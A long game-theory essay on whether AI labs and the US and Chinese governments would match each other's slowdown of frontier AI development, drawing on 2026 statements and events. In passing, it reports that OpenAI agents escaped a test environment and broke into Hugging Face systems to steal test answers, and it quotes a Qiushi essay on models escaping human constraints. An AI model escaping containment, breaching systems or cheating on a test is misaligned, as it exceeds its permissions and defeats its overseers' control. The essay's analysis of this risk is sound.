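By then, two presidents had tried something similar. On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, roughly 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for a treaty. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, take tactical weapons off Soviet ships, and stop nuclear tests for a year.

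The speed of the reply and the absence of inspections and penalties both fit an assurance game. The United States had brought its weapons home by July 1992. Russia's record is less clear, and American officials later complained that it had not destroyed everything it had promised to. If they were right, Russia's restraint did not last as well as that of the United States when neither faced punishment. China, a third nuclear power, gave no sign of following.

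However, the payoffs had changed before either side moved. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had dissolved in July 1991, which left American artillery in Germany with few targets for nuclear shells. In August, a failed coup in Moscow raised the danger that the Soviet government would lose control of its warheads. Short-range weapons scattered among army units had become a burden to both governments, and the United States had reason to remove its own even if Gorbachev did nothing. On that reading, the United States had the payoffs of a Harmony game, and Bush risked little by going first.

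The United States had made large cuts for such reasons before, without needing to trust the Soviet Union. According to Hudson Institute's *twelve nonissues and twelve almost nonissues*, the number of weapons in the American nuclear stockpile fell by 30 per cent between 1967 and 1983, mostly because more accurate missiles and other military changes made some weapons less useful.

Bush's offer may still have mattered to Gorbachev, who would have found it harder to disarm first while his state was collapsing. To show that it did, a historian would need private Soviet records of what the leadership planned to do with these weapons if the Americans kept theirs.

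### Which escapes began as assurance games

| Case | The game before the escape | What changed first |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-binding | Probably an assurance game by the late nineteenth century | Pledges and persuasion; factory goods, according to Gates |
| Hockey helmets | Probably an assurance game for most players | Perhaps habits from junior hockey |
| Montreal Protocol | A prisoner's dilemma for many countries, close to Harmony for the United States | The trade ban, then help with costs |
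| Cold War arms race | A prisoner's dilemma for much of the period, disputed by the 1980s | Perhaps the value of getting ahead |
| 1991 withdrawals | Disputed, and possibly Harmony on the American side | The end of the Warsaw Pact and the Moscow coup |

The claim that people were in an assurance game all along fits foot-binding and helmets best, but these cases least resemble a race between companies or states. Thousands of families and hundreds of players made small choices that their neighbours and opponents could see, and no single family or player could ruin the result for everyone else. In the cases that involved governments, the payoffs had usually changed before the restraint began. Anyone who cites these escapes as grounds for hope about AI should therefore be able to point to a similar change in payoffs, or to evidence that the rivals already prefer R to T.

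## What AI companies' words and actions show

Unlike past races, the AI race is still under way, so anyone can ask company leaders whether they would stop if they were certain that every rival had, and then watch what their companies do. A company that would stop rather than pull ahead prefers R to T.

Most of what companies say and do concerns some other pair of outcomes. The table shows what can be inferred from their words and actions, assuming they are sincere and thinking only about the current round.

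| What a company does | What this reveals | Which of the two games it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for everyone to slow down | R > P | Both |
| Races because it expects its rivals to race | P > S | Both |
| Slows down while its rivals race | S > P | Neither |
| Races after its rivals have stopped | T > R | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Holds back after its rivals have stopped, although nobody could punish it for racing | R > T | Assurance game |

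No leading AI company has yet been in the position that the last two rows describe, so the evidence is indirect.

### What the companies have said

At Davos in January 2026, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, Demis Hassabis suggested that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. Dario Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline for AGI, five to ten years, to his own of one or two. When the moderator remarked that he could slow down, Amodei answered that he couldn't while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology, because an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. He said that without that problem, only the competition between him and Hassabis would remain, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

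Neither man offered to slow down. In another session, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he replied "I think so", according to *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. His answer suggests that he prefers a joint pause (R) to a joint race (P), which would rule out Deadlock. It doesn't show whether Google DeepMind would keep to a pause if it could win by breaking it. Transformer called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none would do so alone. Both statements are also true of an assurance game.

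In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI systems that could soon design their own successors. Favaro and Clark proposed building systems to verify that developers around the world had slowed down. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They did not rule out a company acting alone, but thought that a pause by one lab would achieve much less, because it would mainly change who was in front.

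This statement came closer than any other that year to ranking R above T, because it describes what Anthropic would do once its rivals had stopped. But "we expect" is weaker than a promise, and the same systems would let rivals see whether Anthropic was cheating and start racing again if it was. A company that holds back only because cheating would restart the race, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, could make the same offer.

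Favaro and Clark also described the incentive to quietly defect as "enormous", because whoever continued while others paused could inherit the lead. If they meant to include Anthropic, the company may be in a prisoner's dilemma and need inspectors to restrain it as well as its rivals. If they were thinking only of other companies, they may have been describing one side of what Plous called a perceptual dilemma. Or they may have meant that the commercial incentive is enormous but the danger of racing alone is even greater.

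*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of leading AI companies published in July, asks Washington to back international work on tools that would make it possible to pace automated AI research, but offers no restraint itself. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and the total later reached 1,386. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted to be able to pause later but didn't want a pause now.

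Some signatories wanted companies to do more. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He also valued the statement because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge matters most in an assurance game, where a company that wants restraint also has to know that its rivals want it, and that they all know this about each other.

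OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the statement from their official accounts, according to the economics blog Noahpinion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Hassabis proposed that companies share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch. If major risks came to light, the leading labs could then coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reports. This proposal makes restraint depend on evidence of danger and the participation of other labs.

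In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closer to endorsing unconditional restraint. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns" until the industry had common safety standards. This forecast about the industry did not commit OpenAI to anything.

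A few days later came the essay in which Amodei called for pacing the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
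- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic offered inspection unconditionally, but offered to slow down only as part of a joint effort. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

He also said he had seen little sense in the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. A company would not have known what to do with the extra time. He now thought that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, R has risen because safety researchers can make better use of a slowdown. A company that raced in 2023 could therefore have assurance preferences in 2026 without having been insincere in either year.

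Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both backed Amodei's call, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Martin counts Google's leadership among those who agreed. But in agreeing that the industry should slow down, they were again comparing R (everyone slows) with P (everyone races). In doing so, none of the three said what his company would do if the others slowed first.

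### What the companies have done

OpenAI has held back more than once while its rivals carried on. In July, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. The company also deactivated an unreleased research model that had taken part in the breach.

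OpenAI had already promised that if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy, the company would pause development until it had better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the breach might have reached that level, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. Such a promise applies whatever rivals do, but its value depends on who decides when the condition is met.

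In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI gave up revenue and prestige without waiting for any rival to do the same.

By the table's logic, a company that holds back while its rivals race prefers S to P, which is not true in either game. This is probably because a decision about one product has different payoffs from a decision about the whole race. A model that deceives users or exceeds its instructions can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. When the harm falls mainly on the reckless company, the game can be Harmony. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes put safety before a launch, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast OpenAI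 would do research if its rivals stopped, where the danger falls on everyone and the prize is far larger.

The pause in releases was also short. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on its capabilities index, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Two months after the calls for pacing, progress in the best public models had not slowed. But this is weak evidence of how the companies responded, because much of the work on both models may have been done before September.

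OpenAI held back a model, and six weeks later Anthropic released its best one. This does not show how Anthropic would respond if OpenAI stopped, because OpenAI had withheld one product while continuing to develop the next, and Anthropic had no reason to believe that its rival had stopped. The summer's events do not show this either. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models for several weeks and OpenAI limited the release of another, but the US government had intervened in both cases.

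Fortune reported in October that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to invest up to $205 billion in 2026. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP the following year. Data centres can run existing products and safety research as well as train stronger models, so a company that builds them may still be willing to slow down. But debts and long leases make slower growth more expensive, which lowers R.

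Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given the work that safety required (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*), while Anthropic filed amended papers for its listing in November. The delay may deprive OpenAI of money, and it postpones the day when public shareholders can press for faster growth. It may also have been convenient, because fears of AI catastrophe had risen sharply when Altman spoke (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*), making it a poor time to sell shares in an AI company.

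### Why racing is weak evidence

The companies' decisions to race don't show that they want to race or that their statements are for show. Economists often trust what people choose over what they say they want, but a choice reveals a preference only between the available options. When its rivals are racing, a company can only choose between holding back alone (S) and racing too (P). Companies haven't been offered a choice between mutual restraint (R) and racing while others hold back (T), so their actions don't reveal which of those they prefer.

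A company that wants mutual restraint but does not trust its rivals to hold back will build data centres and release models as fast as a company in a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies also have reason to call for everyone to slow down.

A company's call for a joint slowdown should change an observer's mind about its preferences very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the observer thinks the company is equally likely to have assurance preferences or prisoner's dilemma preferences. Suppose also that it would call for a joint slowdown 90 per cent of the time if it had assurance preferences, and 80 per cent of the time if it had prisoner's dilemma preferences. Hearing the call would then raise the probability of assurance preferences from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent.

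Admitting inspectors should count for more, because a company that plans to race in secret has more to hide. If companies with assurance preferences would admit inspectors 60 per cent of the time and other companies only 20 per cent, admitting them raises the probability that a company has assurance preferences from 50 to 75 per cent. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is an act of this kind, and how much it reveals about the company's preferences depends on what the evaluators could uncover.

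### What the critics get right

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, thinks evaluators working inside an AI company could uncover very little. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators would earn far less than the staff beside them and would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example.

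If Karpf is right, a company that means to cheat could admit evaluators almost as safely as an honest one. In the calculation above, if cheaters would admit evaluators 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, the probability of assurance preferences rises only to 60 per cent. But his objection is a reason to give evaluators more independence and legal backing. Amodei asked governments to require other frontier companies to match the commitment, and a legal requirement could also make it harder for Anthropic to withdraw.

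Others suspect regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has made this charge against Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE. Karpf makes the related charge that Anthropic wants the government to mandate testing that Anthropic already does. If rules cost rivals more than they cost Anthropic, the company could profit from them even if nobody slowed down, so its calls for pacing would not even show that it prefers R to P. This suspicion fits safety tests better than limits on speed, because a speed limit that applied to every leading company would hold back the leader too.

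A leader might still want such a limit because it would freeze its lead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. A selfish preference can still be sincere. If a slowdown protects Anthropic's lead, R is high for Anthropic, and it has more reason to keep its word. But the same terms lower R for everyone behind it, just as the American offer of a freeze in the 1960s lowered it for the Soviet Union. Altman and Musk welcomed pacing before the companies had agreed on any terms, so their support does not show that they would accept second or third place.

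The opposite suspicion applies to companies that trail. Favaro and Clark warned that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up, and a trailing company might support one for that reason. It could hold back until it caught up and then race. Whether a company is ahead or behind when it speaks therefore matters less than whether it would accept the same rules if its position changed.

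Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also notes that, days before the June essay, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation approaching a trillion dollars. A warning that one's product may soon improve itself could attract investors as well as alarm them. But AI stocks fell after the September calls, so by then talk of slowing down carried at least some financial risk for a company about to sell shares. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he says but concludes that his commercial ambitions come first, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

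The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), proposed a stricter test of sincerity. He argued that a leading lab that wants a slowdown should stop using its best model for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. Howard, who opposes a slowdown himself, said that Anthropic was doing the opposite. But to pass this test, the leader would have to hold back while others race. Refusing shows only that a company prefers P to S, as it would in either game. The rule also might not stop the frontier from advancing, since a follower could use the best model to build a better one.

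### Whose preferences count

A company's staff, executives and investors may rank the outcomes differently. Staff have the least power to set the company's pace, but some of them also have the least to gain from sounding responsible. On the day the July statement appeared, 267 of its 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). Because anonymous signatories could expect no public credit, their signatures are good evidence that concern about speed inside the companies is real, though they don't show what those people would do if a rival stopped.

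Investors may push AI companies to keep racing. An investor who owns shares in several of them gains little when one takes business from another, but loses if they all grow more slowly. That investor may prefer a joint race to a joint slowdown, as in the game Deadlock, unless the risk of disaster outweighs the lost profits. Investors with a stake in only one company also gain if it races alone. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so many people have a stake in continued growth.

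Whether a company would match a pause depends on the preferences of whoever makes that decision once rivals have stopped. A chief executive might sincerely promise to match a pause, then face a board that sees a chance to win. When Hassabis or Amodei describes what he would like, he may therefore be describing his own preferences accurately but not his company's.

### What would settle the question

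In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call from the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws for the leading labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Signing one would be a welcome step, but it would reveal less about their preferences than it seems to. If the agreement had strong penalties, companies in a prisoner's dilemma would want to sign it too, because it would give them R instead of P. If it had none, a company that meant to cheat could sign at no cost. Refusing fair and enforceable terms would be more revealing, since it would suggest that a company did not want mutual restraint at all. (Antitrust law gives companies another possible reason to refuse, and the White House accord that some of them did sign sets no limit on speed.)

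Better evidence would come from a company that kept to a slower pace after learning that its rivals had slowed, even though it could have sped up without quick punishment. As a small-scale trial, one company could suspend a particular kind of training run for a month, with outsiders confirming it, and its rivals could then match the pause or use the month to get ahead. A rival that used the month to get ahead would show that it gives in even to a small temptation, but matching the pause would show less, because a company that cooperates when little is at stake might still cheat for a larger prize.

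Internal plans could reveal more than public behaviour. A company that intends to match a pause should have worked out which training runs it would stop, how it would redeploy the computing power and who could overrule the decision. If it has instead budgeted for faster training when rivals stop, its leaders' speeches should carry little weight as evidence of its intentions.

### How far the evidence favours assurance

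The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. They have said so over several months, their senior researchers have said it in stronger terms, and it is odd to tell this to investors who want growth. There is much weaker evidence that they would also slow down if a rival did.

The evidence is best for Anthropic, which has said what it would do if others verifiably stopped and has agreed to let outsiders monitor it. Anthropic is somewhat more likely than not to have assurance preferences, though its own description of the incentive to cheat counts against this. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 is the largest sacrifice any of these companies has made for caution, but it concerned a flawed product and so is weak evidence about T, the payoff from defecting while others cooperate. The evidence for Google DeepMind is Hassabis's support for a coordinated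 slowdown, and for xAI it is little more than Musk's endorsement of Amodei's call. Neither is enough to say which game the company is in.

A rival deciding whether to hold back would need more than this. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic has assurance preferences. It can then be at most 60 per cent confident that Anthropic will hold back. In the running example, that could be enough for the rival to hold back too if the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, but it falls just short if the risk is 15 per cent.

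## What the United States' and China's words and actions show

American officials give much the same reason for not slowing down as Amodei did at Davos, which is that a foreign rival would carry on. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Whether the two governments are stuck in the race depends on what each would do if the other stopped, and on what each expects the other to do.

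### "The Chinese won't pause"

Bessent's remark fits both games. It shows only that he expects China to race and would rather race than hold back alone. He didn't say what the United States would do if China paused.

He added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". This claim concerns L, the value of losing, which affects fear but not greed. In the running example with a 20 per cent risk of disaster, suppose that losing to China is as bad as the disaster itself (L = −9 instead of −1). This is still an assurance game, but each side now needs to be 80 per cent confident that the other will pause, instead of 44 per cent. A government that thought China very unlikely to pause would race, even if it would gladly match a real pause.

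The remark, if taken seriously, is also an argument for a deal. If L is −9, the United States would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race unless its chance of winning was above 90 per cent, even with no risk of disaster. An official who thinks losing would be that bad and still doesn't want a mutual pause must be almost certain of winning or think that no pause would hold.

Other American statements give more evidence about T, the payoff from being ahead alone. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and he ranked it above worries about safety and jobs, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (观察者网, 2026). In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China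 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These statements suggest that T is above R because they give reasons to be ahead as well as to avoid falling behind, though a negotiator would also say such things to get better terms.

The US government's actions are harder to interpret. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Export controls slow a rival without slowing the country that imposes them. A government determined to dominate would want them, but so would one that expects its rival to race and wants to be less vulnerable when that happens.

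### Three meetings and no speed limit

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and each meeting produced something on AI:

- In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would start talks on AI. China specialists who assessed the visit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the promise of the new channels uncertain.
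- In Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought that the summit's new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.
- In Shenzhen in November, according to Bessent, they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human being involved. Trump said they would also do some "joint guardrails", as the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*.

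The two governments' September commitments do not limit how fast either country develops AI. Their texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up the incident channel. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

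Two governments would want an incident channel in almost any game. Even in Deadlock, where both prefer to race, neither wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack. The military agreement concerns how they use AI, which is a different game from how fast they build it, just as firing nuclear weapons is a different game from building them. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said American labs had to keep their lead.

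Trump's "joint guardrails" may mean more, since two months earlier he had been reluctant to add any. But guardrails could be safety tests that don't slow AI development, like those in the White House accord with AI companies. China's published record of the meeting is too short to show what he meant.

### What Chinese officials and journals say about losing control

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion,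 when AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also wrote that no country could manage such risks alone.

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A government that believed the warning would consider both the probability of disaster and the damage from it to be high, and might well rank R above T. But the warning takes up two sentences of a long essay that also covers deepfakes, cyberattacks and the gap between rich and poor countries. Some readers think it reflects the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

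Qing Yuan doesn't propose slowing down either. A shorter article on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026), calls for innovation and risk control to advance together, with safety red lines and AI always under human control. A government could want all of that and still prefer a mutual race to a mutual slowdown. So these texts are evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but not that China prefers a mutual slowdown to a mutual race, let alone to racing while the United States slows down.

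The essay is clearer about distrust. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries' repeated export controls for declining trust between the major powers, and says this decline holds back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The website article suggests first building trust through less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A government with assurance preferences might propose this, but so might one that wanted the chip controls lifted and no limits on its own labs.

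### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Bessent assumes that both countries have the same goal. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition between them, describes the Communist Party as "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power and says the Party has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. It also says that China gives high priority to using AI throughout its economy and government. That goal is different from building superintelligence first, though a country can pursue both.

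The evidence from Chinese companies is mixed too. jacquesthibs has the impression that they take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Yet Zhipu, one of the leading labs, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Zhou Li points out in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), an essay on AI development and governance, that three leading Chinese developers have published the weights of strong models. A lab that thought coming first would be decisive probably wouldn't give its best work to competitors, but a lab in second place might do so to win users from the leader. The companies' plans are also weak evidence of what China's leaders want.

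If China's leaders are not chasing superintelligence, an agreement might be easier to reach, depending on what it restrains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they think superintelligence would be worth little to whoever built it (W = 0.1, L = −0.1), see a 2 per cent chance of a disaster worth −9, and value the growth from ordinary AI progress at 0.5.

| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
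| **Ban on superintelligence only** | 0 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.28 | Assurance game |
| **Slowdown of all advanced AI** | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.78 | Deadlock |

The same Chinese government would match a narrow US ban but reject a general slowdown. An American official who saw the rejection might conclude that China was determined to win the race to superintelligence, when it was protecting its economic growth. Developing superintelligence and developing AI for economic growth use the same chips and data centres, so a narrow ban may be hard to separate from a broad one.

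### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead, because an authoritarian government could use powerful AI to repress its own citizens and gain military power over others. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the two countries are about even, so labs in both countries feel pressure to skip precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

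Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain from the controls it recommends, but part of its argument matches the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes more care when its lead is bigger. A country could stop for six months and still be in front if it were 18 months ahead, but not if it were one month ahead.

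A wide lead has a different effect on a mutual pause. Suppose that the United States would win a contested race nine times out of ten, and that everything else is as in the running example:

| Risk of disaster | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause | Wants a mutual pause but would break it |
| 9% | Wants a mutual pause but would break it | Wants a mutual pause but would break it |
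| 20% | Would match a pause if 59% confident in China | Would match a pause if 14% confident in the United States |

If the risk is low, the United States, as the favourite, sees no reason to negotiate. If the risk is high, each country would pause if the other did, but the United States would need more confidence that China would pause than the 44 per cent that equal rivals need, because it would give up a likely victory if it stopped alone. China would need much less confidence because it would probably lose the race anyway.

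In the table, a pause is worth 0 to both sides, but a real pause would freeze China in second place, which lowers R for China. At a 20 per cent risk, China would still match the pause unless it valued second place below −1, which is as bad as losing the race. At a 12 per cent risk, it would cheat if it valued second place below −0.2. Anthropic's plan could therefore make the United States more careful while making China less willing to stop. The Soviet Union likewise refused a freeze that would have left it behind.

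Military advantage can also change the game, depending on why a government values it. If AI would let the winner dominate its rival, so that winning is worth 3 and losing −3, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at a 25 per cent risk instead of 10. If a government only fears being dominated, losing is worth −3 but winning is still worth 1. The game then still changes at 10 per cent, though at a 20 per cent risk each side has to be 62 per cent confident that the other will cooperate. Bessent gives a defensive reason when he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Anthropic gives defensive reasons too, but it also expects a commanding lead to bring "significant leverage" over Beijing, which is a reason to want to be ahead even of a rival that has stopped.

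### How each side explains the other's interest in talks

Katzke and Futerman think that mutual fear, not a wish to dominate, keeps such a race going. The two countries' comments on each other fit this view. In June, according to Guancha, Bessent said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead. Before the September summit, Asia Times reports, Chinese state media and commentators said that the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected that further American controls would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. If each side treats the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness, neither learns from the talks that the other might hold back. Two governments with assurance preferences could end up in Plous's perceptual dilemma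 in this way.

But fear doesn't rule out ambition, and the two governments may not have the same preferences. Taken at their word, Bessent considers a Chinese lead a bigger risk than unsafe AI, while Qing Yuan considers loss of control a possible threat to human survival. If their leaders agree with them, the United States is a hard-liner and China would match a pause. China would then race because it expects the United States to race, and no Chinese promise could change the outcome unless American officials first raised their estimate of the risk or something changed their payoffs.

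The reverse is also possible. A future American administration might fear losing control of AI while China's leaders see it mainly as an industry. If neither government takes the risk of disaster seriously, they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they are evenly matched, but a country that is clearly likely to win would rather race than sign any agreement.

On the public evidence, the American government in late 2026 is probably closer to a hard-liner than to a willing partner. Its senior officials say they want to lead, and they rank safety below leading. Neither they nor their Chinese counterparts came out of the three meetings with an offer like Anthropic's in June, to slow down if others verifiably did. This is an inference from speeches, and Trump's change of tone in November makes it less certain. The evidence on China is too thin for even a tentative judgment. Its official texts show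 concern about control and a commitment to growth, but not which would take priority if the two conflicted.

### Evidence that would settle it

The best public evidence of either government's preferences would be a conditional offer. The government would commit its country's labs to a stated pace as long as the other country's labs kept to it too, and leave negotiators to work out how to check compliance. The terms matter as much as the offer, because a government reveals most when it accepts terms that give up something it is known to want. The United States would do this by accepting a pause that let China catch up, and China by accepting one that kept it in second place.

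China's planned legislation could provide evidence of its preferences without any negotiation. If the law is enforced, lets regulators stop a dangerous training run, and covers state-backed and military projects, Chinese officials may at some point halt a leading lab while American labs carry on. That would show that they sometimes prefer safety to speed even when they act alone. The US government has the power to restrain its own labs, since it has already made Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models for several weeks. Private instructions to negotiators would be better evidence than either, if historians ever get to read them, because they would show what each government planned to do if the other agreed.

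## Changing beliefs: monitoring, promises and signals

Two labs don't need to be forced to hold back if each would match the other's restraint, but each needs enough evidence about the other to raise its confidence above p*. A lab can provide that evidence by talking, making a sacrifice, promising to do whatever its rival does, or letting outsiders monitor it. How useful each kind of evidence is depends largely on whether a hard-liner would provide it too.

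### Talk

In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann described a stag hunt with the payoffs R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. The safe move guarantees at least 7, so a player needs to be 87.5 per cent confident that the other will try for 9 before trying for it too. Aumann argued that if Alice promises Bob she will try for 9, Bob learns nothing about what she will do. She would make the same promise if she intended to play safe, because she would then get 8 if Bob believed her and 7 if he didn't.

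The objection holds whenever T is higher than P. It doesn't apply to Skyrms's hunters, because a man who has decided to chase a hare gets 3 whatever his partner does, so he gains nothing by lying. In the running example, however, T is higher than P unless disaster is certain, so a lab that means to race gains if its rival believes its promise of restraint.

In experiments, people were more honest than this suggests. Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) by letting one player send the other a message before they moved. Most senders promised to cooperate and did so, and their partners believed them. Messages helped much less when senders had to choose their move before writing. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton, in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), compared a game like Aumann's with one in which a player who plans to play safe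 has no reason to mislead. Messages predicted people's moves less accurately in the game like Aumann's.

The players in these experiments knew each other's payoffs, so they knew that their partners also did best by cooperating. A lab doesn't know this about its rival. Baliga and Sjöström found that when preferences are hidden, talk makes restraint likely only if hard-liners are very rare.

### Steps a hard-liner would not take

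In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that states reassure each other with costly signals, which are gestures small enough for a trustworthy state to risk but too large for an untrustworthy one. He interpreted Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s as such signals.

The running example shows how such a step can work. Suppose a lab puts the risk of disaster at 15 per cent, so it will hold back only if it is at least 63 per cent confident that its rival will too. It thinks its rival is equally likely to be a willing lab, which also puts the risk at 15 per cent, or a hard-liner, which puts it at 5 per cent. Unless something changes, both labs will race.

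- If the lab came to trust a willing rival, both would hold back. The rival's payoff would rise from −1.35 to 0, a gain of 1.35.
- If the lab came to trust a hard-liner, the hard-liner would race alone. Its payoff would rise from −0.45 to 0.50, a gain of 0.95.

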